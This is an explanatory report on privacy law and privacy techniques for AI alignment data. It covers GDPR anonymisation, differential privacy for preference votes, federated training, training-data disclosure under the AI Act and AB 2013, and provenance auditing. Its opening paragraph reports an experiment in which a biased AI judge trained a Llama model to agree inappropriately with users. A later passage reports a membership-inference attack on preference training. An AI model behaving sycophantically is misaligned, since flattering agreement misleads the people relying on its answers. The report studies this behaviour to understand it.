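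The researchers trained a small Llama model under each rubric, and under another that favoured the opposite value. The models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages when the rubric emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice. Human raters have biases too, but thousands of them don't all share the same bias, whereas a single judge can repeat its error in every score.

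Both methods still depend on real people's data. AI feedback removed the need for new votes in the rubric experiment, but its 30,823 requests were written by people and came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The values came from a catalogue that other researchers had compiled from 308,210 real conversations. A model that writes synthetic patients also learned from real people's text how patients write. If the lab gives it users' chats as examples, the lab is processing those chats and needs a legal basis, and the output may repeat a rare detail from them.

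### Why free-text chats seldom become anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a lab that could anonymise its chats would have no further objections or withdrawals to handle. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to tell whether data are anonymous. They are still in draft and were open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

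The basic test asks whether the information relates to a person and whether anyone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. The risk may be above zero but must be insignificant. The EDPB offers three criteria for checking this:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that belongs to one individual.
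- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to other data about the same individual.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular individual that could affect their rights or interests and that general knowledge would not have told them.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. If the data fail any of the three, the lab has to examine who could obtain the data, what else those people know, and whether they could single anyone out.

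*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area, diagnosed with Parkinson's disease two years ago, who asks about changing medication. The message contains no name, but the combination of details is probably unique, so the message fails the first criterion. A colleague who has noticed the engineer's trembling hands could match the message to the engineer and learn the diagnosis and the drug. The lab could remove the job and the city without harming the medical question, but not the age or the drug.

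Longer chats are harder to anonymize because each message adds details. If even one person is still identifiable after editing, the whole dataset is personal data unless the lab handles the identifiable parts separately. If careful editing left one chat in a thousand identifiable, that would be about 60 of the lab's 60,000 chats. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, and advises companies to reassess the risk periodically.

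The lab keeps its users' original conversations so that users can reread them. It could therefore identify the author of a supposedly anonymous copy by searching the originals for a matching sentence. The copy would remain personal data for the lab, even if it might be anonymous for an outside researcher. A researcher's promise not to identify anyone helps only a little, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on identification as equivalent to a legal one.

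Anonymising users can still leave other people's personal data in what they wrote. In May 2026 the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026), made this point about a European Commission plan to make Google share users' search data with competitors. The plan required Google to anonymise the person searching, but she noted that the GDPR would still apply to other individuals in the data. She added that the proposed measures might not be enough for anonymisation in other circumstances. Similarly, removing a daughter's identity from a chat about her mother can leave the mother's personal data in the chat.

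Anonymisation works much better for totals, such as how many users disliked each version of the assistant. Even totals can reveal something about individuals in a small group. The EDPB describes a manager who learns that everyone on the team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company culture above three out of five, and who therefore knows that each of them is critical of it. Synthetic data need the same scrutiny, because someone who already knows a few facts about a person may be able to extract more from the data.

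Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so the lab needs a legal basis for it and, with health data, an Article 9 exception. It can't avoid asking for consent by first stripping names from chats about illness. Anonymising the data promptly does count in the lab's favour in the balancing test if it also deletes the originals.

### Adding noise to votes

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. A training method *M* provides it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *O*:

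P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. For its third criterion, the EDPB suggests a similar comparison that checks whether a conclusion about someone still follows without their record.

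For preference data, the lab first has to decide how *D* and *D′* can differ. If they differ only in which answer one person preferred, the method hides that preference but not the conversation. To hide both, the guarantee has to cover the whole record.

The simplest way to hide individual votes is to reverse some of them at random. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, a computer keeps each vote with probability e / (e + 1), or 73.1%, and reverses it otherwise. Someone who sees a vote for answer A can't be sure that the person chose A, but the lab can still estimate the overall split. If 52% of users prefer a cautious answer, the altered votes will show about 0.731 × 52% + 0.269 × 48% = 50.9%, and the lab can reverse the calculation to recover the 52%. It needs about 4.7 times as many votes to reach the same precision as with unaltered votes.

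Training on reversed votes without a correction teaches the model weaker preferences than people have. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by randomising how each comparison moves the model. If a comparison would normally move the model by 0.5 towards the preferred answer, then at ε = 1 the method moves it by 1.08 towards that answer with probability 73.1%, and by 1.08 away from it otherwise. The average movement is still 0.731 × 1.08 − 0.269 × 1.08 = 0.5, but no single step reliably reveals the vote.

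They tested the method on HH-RLHF's 161,000 comparisons. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer people preferred. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | No privacy | Their method, ε = 1 | Reversed votes, ε = 1 | Their method, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
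| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 61.1% |

At ε = 1, differential privacy lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points. Most results come from a single training run, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so the smallest losses are uncertain. Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the damage. The Pythia model's average margin between preferred and rejected answers fell by half, which means it learned the preferences less strongly.

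The guarantee covers a single vote used once. If a user rates ten answers, an observer can learn more about her by combining her ten votes. Training on the data three times triples ε for each vote. The lab still sees the original votes, since the method protects people only against those who examine the model.

### Hiding the whole conversation

Hiding votes helps when the requests are public and the opinions are sensitive, as when raters compare answers about abortion or immigration. In the lab's health chats, the thumbs-up is the least sensitive part. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough when the requests are sensitive.

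The standard way to protect a whole record is to calculate each example's adjustment to the model, cap its size, and add random noise to the total. When Jiang and colleagues tried this with ε = 16, accuracy fell from 64% to 55% and training took six times as long. The formal guarantee was still weak, because it allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of e^16, or almost nine million. Real attacks usually achieve far less than this limit allows, but a lab couldn't cite the guarantee as proof that its users are protected.

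Cho and Sun reduce the loss from privacy noise by adding the noise only while training the reward model. The assistant then learns from that model's scores, and no use of the scores can weaken the privacy guarantee. In their theory, the error due to privacy shrinks with the square of the number of comparisons, while the ordinary error shrinks only in proportion to the number, so privacy accounts for a smaller share of the error in larger datasets.

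In one simulation with 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, their method fell short of the best possible result by 0.024, compared with 0.059 when they added noise at both stages and 0.270 when they trained the assistant directly with noise. The advantage over direct training largely disappeared when they let the assistant move further from its starting point. The simulated task had only seven features, so these figures are weak evidence of the loss in a real assistant. They also report that their method outperformed earlier private methods with a two-billion-parameter model.

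If a lab that used this approach trained the assistant on real users' requests in the next stage, those requests would influence the assistant without any noise. The lab could use invented requests instead.

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, tested a cheaper measure that offers no guarantee. They added synthetic comparisons in which the preferred answer withheld a private identifier and the rejected one disclosed it. Without these examples, an attacker shown one comparison that the model had trained on and one that it hadn't could tell them apart about 80% of the time. With them, the rate fell to between 60% and 63%, though the improvement varied by type of data. The tests were small, with at most 100 training comparisons in each attack. The 80% figure is more useful to a lab because it shows that an attacker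 can identify which comparisons a model learned from even after brief training on a small dataset.

### Federated training

In federated training, a hospital or phone keeps its own ratings and trains a copy of the model on them. It sends back only the changes to the model, which a central server averages with those from other participants. In a decentralised version, participants exchange changes directly. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, propose this for preference data, arguing that it would let communities contribute without giving up control of their data.

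Their paper proposes the approach but gives no experimental results for it. It lists several unsolved problems, including how to distinguish a participant who is sabotaging the model from one with unusual but genuine preferences. The changes can also reveal something about the data, so participants may still need to add noise.

The paper calls the approach "architecturally compliant", which goes too far. The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines cite a Court of Justice ruling that an organisation can be a joint controller of data it cannot access. A lab that decides what a model should learn on users' phones, and for what purpose, would probably still need a legal basis.

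### What the lab could replace in its 200,000 items

| Source | Possible substitute | What the lab would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public forum exchanges (80,000) | Synthetic exchanges that clinicians check | Members correcting each other, and later reports of what the illness turned out to be |
| Users' chats (60,000) | Mostly synthetic chats and cases written by clinicians, with several thousand chats from users who consent | Rambling accounts, contradictions and combinations of problems that nobody thought to invent |
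| Rated replies (40,000) | Clinicians' comparisons for accuracy, paid raters' for clarity, and totals of users' clicks | The reactions of people with something at stake |
| Flagged conversations (5,000) | Examples that clinicians and staff write, with consented conversations kept for testing | Indirect signs of distress and new ways of misusing the assistant |
| Paid raters' work (15,000) | AI feedback for some of the choices | An independent check on the AI judge |

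Differential privacy could protect the real conversations that remain, but it would not remove any of these sources. It would also reduce accuracy, and the lab would have to measure by how much.

Good substitutes weaken the legal case for using real chats, most clearly where the lab relies on legitimate interest. The necessity step is to check whether there is an "equally effective and less intrusive way" to achieve the purpose, in the words of the EDPB's scraping draft. If an assistant trained on 10,000 real chats and 50,000 synthetic ones missed no more emergencies than one trained on 60,000 real chats, the lab would have shown that it didn't need the other 50,000 real chats.

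A model trained on the mixed dataset might perform as well overall but still miss more emergencies when people write about a relative, which would make the dataset less effective for carers. The lab can find that out only by testing on real conversations, so it would still need perhaps a few hundred from each important group.

It is harder to say what "equally effective" means for privacy techniques. Predicting people's preferences one percentage point less accurately might make no difference to the advice patients receive, or it might affect the few cases where caution matters most. A lab that rejects these techniques because of such a loss should have to show that it would make a noticeable difference to patients.

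Consent weakens this objection because those users chose to help. But data minimisation still applies, so an authority could ask why the lab collects 60,000 chats about health worries when 10,000 would be enough.

The necessity step also affects competition awkwardly. A company that has trained on years of users' chats can probably generate more convincing synthetic ones than a new company can. The newcomer would then have the stronger claim to need real conversations, because the established company could rely on what it had already collected.

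## Recording and auditing where training data came from

A lab may have to prove years later that it needed 10,000 real chats, or that it deleted one when a user withdrew consent. The lab can't prove either from the model, so it needs provenance, the record of where data came from, under what terms, and what the lab did to it. European and Californian laws require several such records. Companies usually keep the detailed ones private and publish only vague ones.

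### The records and who reads them

| Record | What it contains | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate-interest assessment | The lab's reasoning on the three-step test | The lab, and any authority that asks |
| Impact assessment (Article 35 GDPR) | A description of the processing, why it is necessary, the risks to people and the safeguards | The same |
| Record of processing (Article 30 GDPR) | Purposes, types of people and data, recipients, planned deletion dates | The same |
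| Technical documentation (Article 53 AI Act) | The type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and filtered them | The European Commission's AI Office, on request |
| Privacy notice (Articles 13 and 14 GDPR) | Purposes, legal basis, sources, rights | Everyone |
| Training-data summary (Article 53 AI Act) | The main sources of training data, on an official template | Everyone |
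| AB 2013 documentation (California) | A high-level summary of the datasets | Everyone |

The need for a legitimate-interest assessment follows from the GDPR's accountability principle, though the regulation does not name one, since a lab can hardly show that it applied the three-step test without a written record. The GDPR expressly requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The hypothetical lab needs one because it handles health data on a large scale. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the lab must consult the authority before it starts processing.

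Authorities also expect supporting evidence. According to Matheson's *EDPB publishes eagerly anticipated opinion on AI models*, a developer's file should include any advice from its data protection officer and the measures it took during design to make identification less likely. *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (Newman, 2026) reports that a commissioner at Ireland's DPC said the regulator can review whether developers apply the balancing test correctly.

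No law requires a lab to publish either assessment. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB suggests publishing the impact assessment as one way to protect people whom a scraper can't inform individually. If the lab published it without the security details, outsiders could check its claim that synthetic exchanges performed worse than real ones.

### Article 14 notices and lists of sources

Article 14 of the GDPR sets out what a controller must tell people when it obtains their data from a source other than themselves. It applies to scraped posts and to what a user tells a chatbot about her mother. A privacy notice written only for account holders therefore leaves out many of the people whose data is in an alignment dataset.

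Where a public notice replaces individual messages, "publicly available data" would not be a sufficient description of the sources under the EDPB draft. The notice should state:

- the types of data, the purposes and the legal basis;
- the sources, as precisely as possible, and whether they are open to the public;
- the characteristics of any crawler;
- if a complete list is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which kinds of source are missing from it and why.

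The draft also recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses, with collection dates. A lab that uses a dataset someone else scraped should link to the scraper's website and explain how the scraper collected the data.

Anthropic meets part of this standard. Its training notice addresses people without accounts, names its crawler, and states that the crawler respects robots.txt and does not bypass CAPTCHAs. But the notice describes sources only in general terms, such as web pages and "non-public datasets obtained from businesses", and does not itself list domains or collection dates. These omissions fall short of what authorities may soon expect, but they don't prove a violation, since the EDPB's draft is not final.

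The hypothetical lab has less excuse for a general description, because its 80,000 exchanges come from a single forum. It can name the forum, the section and the month of collection. Listing every thread is riskier, because anyone could then match an edited training example to the original post and its username. It would be better to offer a search box where members enter the address of their own thread to learn whether the lab used it.

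### The AI Act's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, developers must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the time they put it on the EU market. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

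Large developers were slow to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies' documentation described training data only very briefly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries across all developers by 12 January 2026.

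Developers published more summaries of their training data as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives these figures as of 7 August. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It graded 64 of the 80 on transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it).

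| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades measure disclosure, so a developer could earn an A for fully describing unlawful training. The researchers who assigned them also campaign for more openness, but the faults they listed in August are concrete. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for domains. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could work out which pages they had trained on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal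 content, which leaves unclear whether it did.

Companies can point out that the AI Act's preamble asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and that detailed lists would help competitors. These are reasonable arguments for a short summary, but weaker ones for omitting something the template specifically requests.

Part of the problem for alignment data is the template, which has sections for public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data, synthetic data and other sources, but none specifically for ratings or safety data. The hypothetical lab could report that it used conversations with its assistant without mentioning that 5,000 of them were flagged. Researchers also have little to assess in the user-data section. Of the 242 checks Blankvoort and colleagues devised for a summary, only 14 concern user data. The August review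 found that developers rarely explain how they keep up with users' requests about their data.

Anthropic's training notice is more specific than the template on this point, because it lists feedback and flagged conversations as sources. It doesn't specify how many of these conversations the company used or for which models, so a user who learns that her rating might have helped train a model can't tell whether it helped train the one she is talking to.

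This makes it hard for anyone outside a company to check its compliance. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, complains that privacy watchdogs can't assess whether developers have trained on sensitive data. By the time of the later count, the AI Office was investigating compliance. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

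### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them, and whether they include personal information.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their first disclosures, kept closely to the statute's wording, "high-level summary", and gave no details of particular datasets they regard as competitively sensitive. Such general descriptions reveal little about ratings or safety data.

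The answer on personal information may also mislead European readers, because AB 2013 uses the definition in California's privacy law, which excludes most information that people have made public. The hypothetical lab could therefore correctly state in its California disclosure that its forum exchanges contain no personal information, and in its European notice that the same exchanges are personal data.

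AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. xAI, which develops Grok, challenged the statute in federal court in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets.

### What Ireland's regulator has seen

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sees many of the documents that companies do not publish. Its September 2026 report covers its supervision of about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. The DPC named Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among the companies it had dealt with. It assessed "thousands of pages" of briefings, risk assessments and other compliance documents, and most of its AI engagements ended in recommendations.

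Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies, and that generative AI accounts for 79% of that quarter. The DPC started 57% of its 498 engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

Transparency was the most common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The DPC warned companies against relying on notices that are hard to find, don't address users, or belong to features people don't use. It also stressed that informing people after the processing does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand.

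Some companies withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate. The DPC gives the example of fraud detection, which criminals might evade if they knew how it worked. Labs could make the same argument about safety classifiers, with some merit, but a lab can tell users that it trains on flagged conversations without revealing which words trigger a flag.

The DPC's supervision is a limited check on provenance. "Thousands of pages" is not much for 180 products. Even 10,000 pages would average about 56 per product, and the impact assessment for a single language model could be longer than that. The announcement mentions documents but no samples of training data, and a regulator that reads only a description of a filter can't tell what the filter missed.

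The Data Protection Commission calls this voluntary supervision a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Its confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to show unfinished plans, but the public learns much less. Users can't check, for example, whether their provider is among the unnamed companies that promised the Commission not to train on private messages.

A missing document can also lead to a formal inquiry. In 2024 the DPC opened one into whether Google had carried out any impact assessment required for its PaLM 2 model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*.

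### What outsiders found in an open dataset

CommonPool is a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images, built in 2023 from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. It is pre-training data for image models, not alignment data, but it shows how much outsiders can discover when they can inspect a dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés.

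The curators had tried to protect people by automatically blurring faces. In their own test, the tool found 90.5% of faces. At that rate, it would miss about 95 million faces in a dataset containing a billion. Hong and colleagues estimated that it had in fact missed at least 100 million. A compliance document that included only the 90.5% figure would be accurate but would give a regulator little idea of how many faces were left unblurred.

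The audit also found weak controls on how the data could be used. The curators intended CommonPool for academic research but released it under a licence that does not forbid commercial use. Users can switch off the blurring when they download the images. The archived pages date from before many websites restricted AI crawlers, and the download software does not check a site's current robots.txt file.

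Openness had drawbacks for the people in the data. The curators published the position of each detected face to make blurring possible, but the positions also make the faces easier to extract. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times, and nobody can take back those copies. The hypothetical lab can't publish its health chats for anyone to inspect, but it can let a few trusted outsiders audit them, as Hong and colleagues did with CommonPool.

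### Deleting data and explaining a model later

How long Anthropic keeps personal data depends partly on how long it needs the data to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior" and how long models trained on the data remain in service. The notice sets no maximum. If a lab's assistant starts telling people with chest pain to rest, for example, engineers will want to see the training examples that taught it to do so, and a patient who sues may want to see them too.

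The GDPR limits what a company can keep for audits, because a controller may hold personal data only as long as the purposes of the processing require. The exceptions to the right to erasure cover legal claims, legal obligations and some research, but not a general wish to be able to explain a model. If they did cover that, a company could justify keeping every conversation for as long as it sold AI.

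In most cases, deleting a few items does little harm to an investigation. If people withdraw 300 of 40,000 ratings, 99.25% remain, and retraining on those will usually reproduce a fault that many examples caused. Rare faults are harder to investigate. Three forum posts with the wrong dose of a drug might cause one, and the evidence disappears if their authors have the posts erased. Someone who planted bad examples could even request deletion to hide them. The lab might be able to keep those examples for a legal claim, but only if it already suspected something.

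The lab can use hashes, like those for usernames on its opt-out list, to make changes to its records detectable, because changing a single letter of a text completely changes its hash. Before training, the lab can attach a long random number to each rating and hash the two together. It then hashes the resulting codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one code remains. The lab deposits that code with an auditor, who can't learn anything about the ratings from it.

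To prove later that a rating was in the set, the lab shows the rating, its random number and one neighbouring code from each level. For 40,000 ratings that means 16 codes, because 40,000 is between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. If a user withdraws, the lab deletes the text and the random number but keeps the rating's code, so the final code still matches. Without the random number, nobody can check a guess at the deleted text against the code.

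This protects the lab's records against later tampering, but it can't explain bad advice. It also proves only what the lab put in the deposited set, not that the lab trained on that set alone. CommonPool uses a simpler version, publishing the address and hash of each image so that users can check whether the image has changed since collection. Once a website removes an image, new users and new auditors can't download it.

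The lab could keep an encrypted archive of the frozen training set until six months after it retires the assistant. It would open the archive only to investigate a serious fault, and would log each access. Storing health data counts as processing it, so the consent request has to mention the archive. If a user withdraws consent, the lab must remove their data from the archive too, unless an exception applies.

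An outside auditor could read a random sample of the training data on the lab's own computers and publish only totals. This works best before training or soon after it, while the data still exist. EU authorities can demand access to personal data under the GDPR, but they rarely have the staff to read thousands of conversations. Companies will not always offer such access voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, refused to let Canadian regulators examine its systems.

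Combining these measures resolves most of the conflict. An early audit checks the contents, the hashes record which version of the data the auditor saw, and the archive stays available for investigations for a limited time. After that, the lab can keep test results and totals for years without keeping anyone's words. A lab that accepts deletion requests will still have to leave some rare faults unexplained.

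### Two records, field by field

The hypothetical lab could keep the following records for one forum exchange and for one chat in which a user asked whether her new tablets were making her dizzy.

| Field | Forum exchange | Rated chat |
|---|---|---|
| Item code | F-017342 | R-008211 |
| Source | The open forum's domain, symptoms section | The lab's assistant, thumbs-up button |
| Date of origin | Posted 14 May 2024 | Rated 2 March 2026 |
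| Date of collection | Scraped 12 January 2026 | Copied to the working set 20 March 2026 |
| Terms at that time | Saved copies of robots.txt and the forum's rules | Saved copy of the consent request, version 2 |
| People concerned | The poster and two repliers | The user; her mother, in one sentence |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interest, assessment of 5 January 2026 | Consent, given 1 March 2026 |
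| Article 9 exception | Health data the poster manifestly made public | Explicit consent, for the user's own health data |
| Information given | Public notice of 20 January 2026 | Consent request; public notice for other people |
| Changes | Usernames dropped, names replaced, remark about a replier's wife removed | Sentence about the mother removed, conversation cut to three messages |
| Last check for refusals | Opt-out list, 20 March 2026: no match | Consent still valid, 9 April 2026 |
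| Permitted use | Worked examples for health advice | Reward model for health advice |
| Models trained on it | Assistant, version 4 | Reward model, version 2 |
| Delete by | Six months after version 4 retires | The same, or on withdrawal |

A script can fill in most fields, because thousands of items share the same terms and assessment. Changes to an item are harder to record well. The entry for the chat should record that the lab removed a sentence about the mother, but not the sentence's content, because that would preserve the detail the lab removed.

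The dates show that the lab wrote its assessment a week before it scraped the forum and gave members two months to opt out. The EDPB recommends that labs record when they scraped each item so that they can show how current the data are. The scraping date also establishes which version of robots.txt applied.

The record leaves out the link between the item code and the user's account, which stays on its separate server.

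### What an auditor should ask

An auditor should run two kinds of test. In the first, she picks a random record and traces it back to the forum or the consent log to check that it is accurate. In the second, she starts from an event outside the dataset, such as a user's withdrawal, and searches the dataset for any of that user's data that shouldn't be there. The second test usually reveals more, because a lab can easily prepare for the first by tidying its records.

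| Question | Sign of a hollow record |
|---|---|
| Did the lab write its assessments before it collected the first item? | The earliest draft is later than the launch, as in OpenAI's Italian case, or has no date |
| What did the lab change because of its impact assessment? | Nothing, and nearly every risk is "low" |
| Which alternatives to real data did it test? | The assessment rejects synthetic data in one sentence, without results |
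| Does each item have its own basis and Article 9 exception? | One basis covers everything, including letters that users pasted in |
| What did the filters miss? | The lab reports how many phone numbers it removed, but never checked a sample of what remained |
| Where are the data of 20 people who recently withdrew? | The lab replies with its deletion policy instead of search results |
| Which models learned from this item? | The record ends when the lab froze the dataset |
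| Do the public notice and the internal records list the same sources? | The notice mentions "public data" while the files name a forum that forbids scraping |

A company can complete all the required documents without assessing the risks properly. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes an impact assessment in which FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low. The club still received a fine under Article 35. Low ratings may be correct, but an auditor should ask for the evidence behind them and find out whether anyone at the company disagreed.

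The auditor also has to choose the sample. If 300 randomly chosen ratings all trace back to valid consent, probably no more than about 400 of the 40,000 (1%) lack it. If the lab picks the 300, the same result shows only that those 300 have valid consent.
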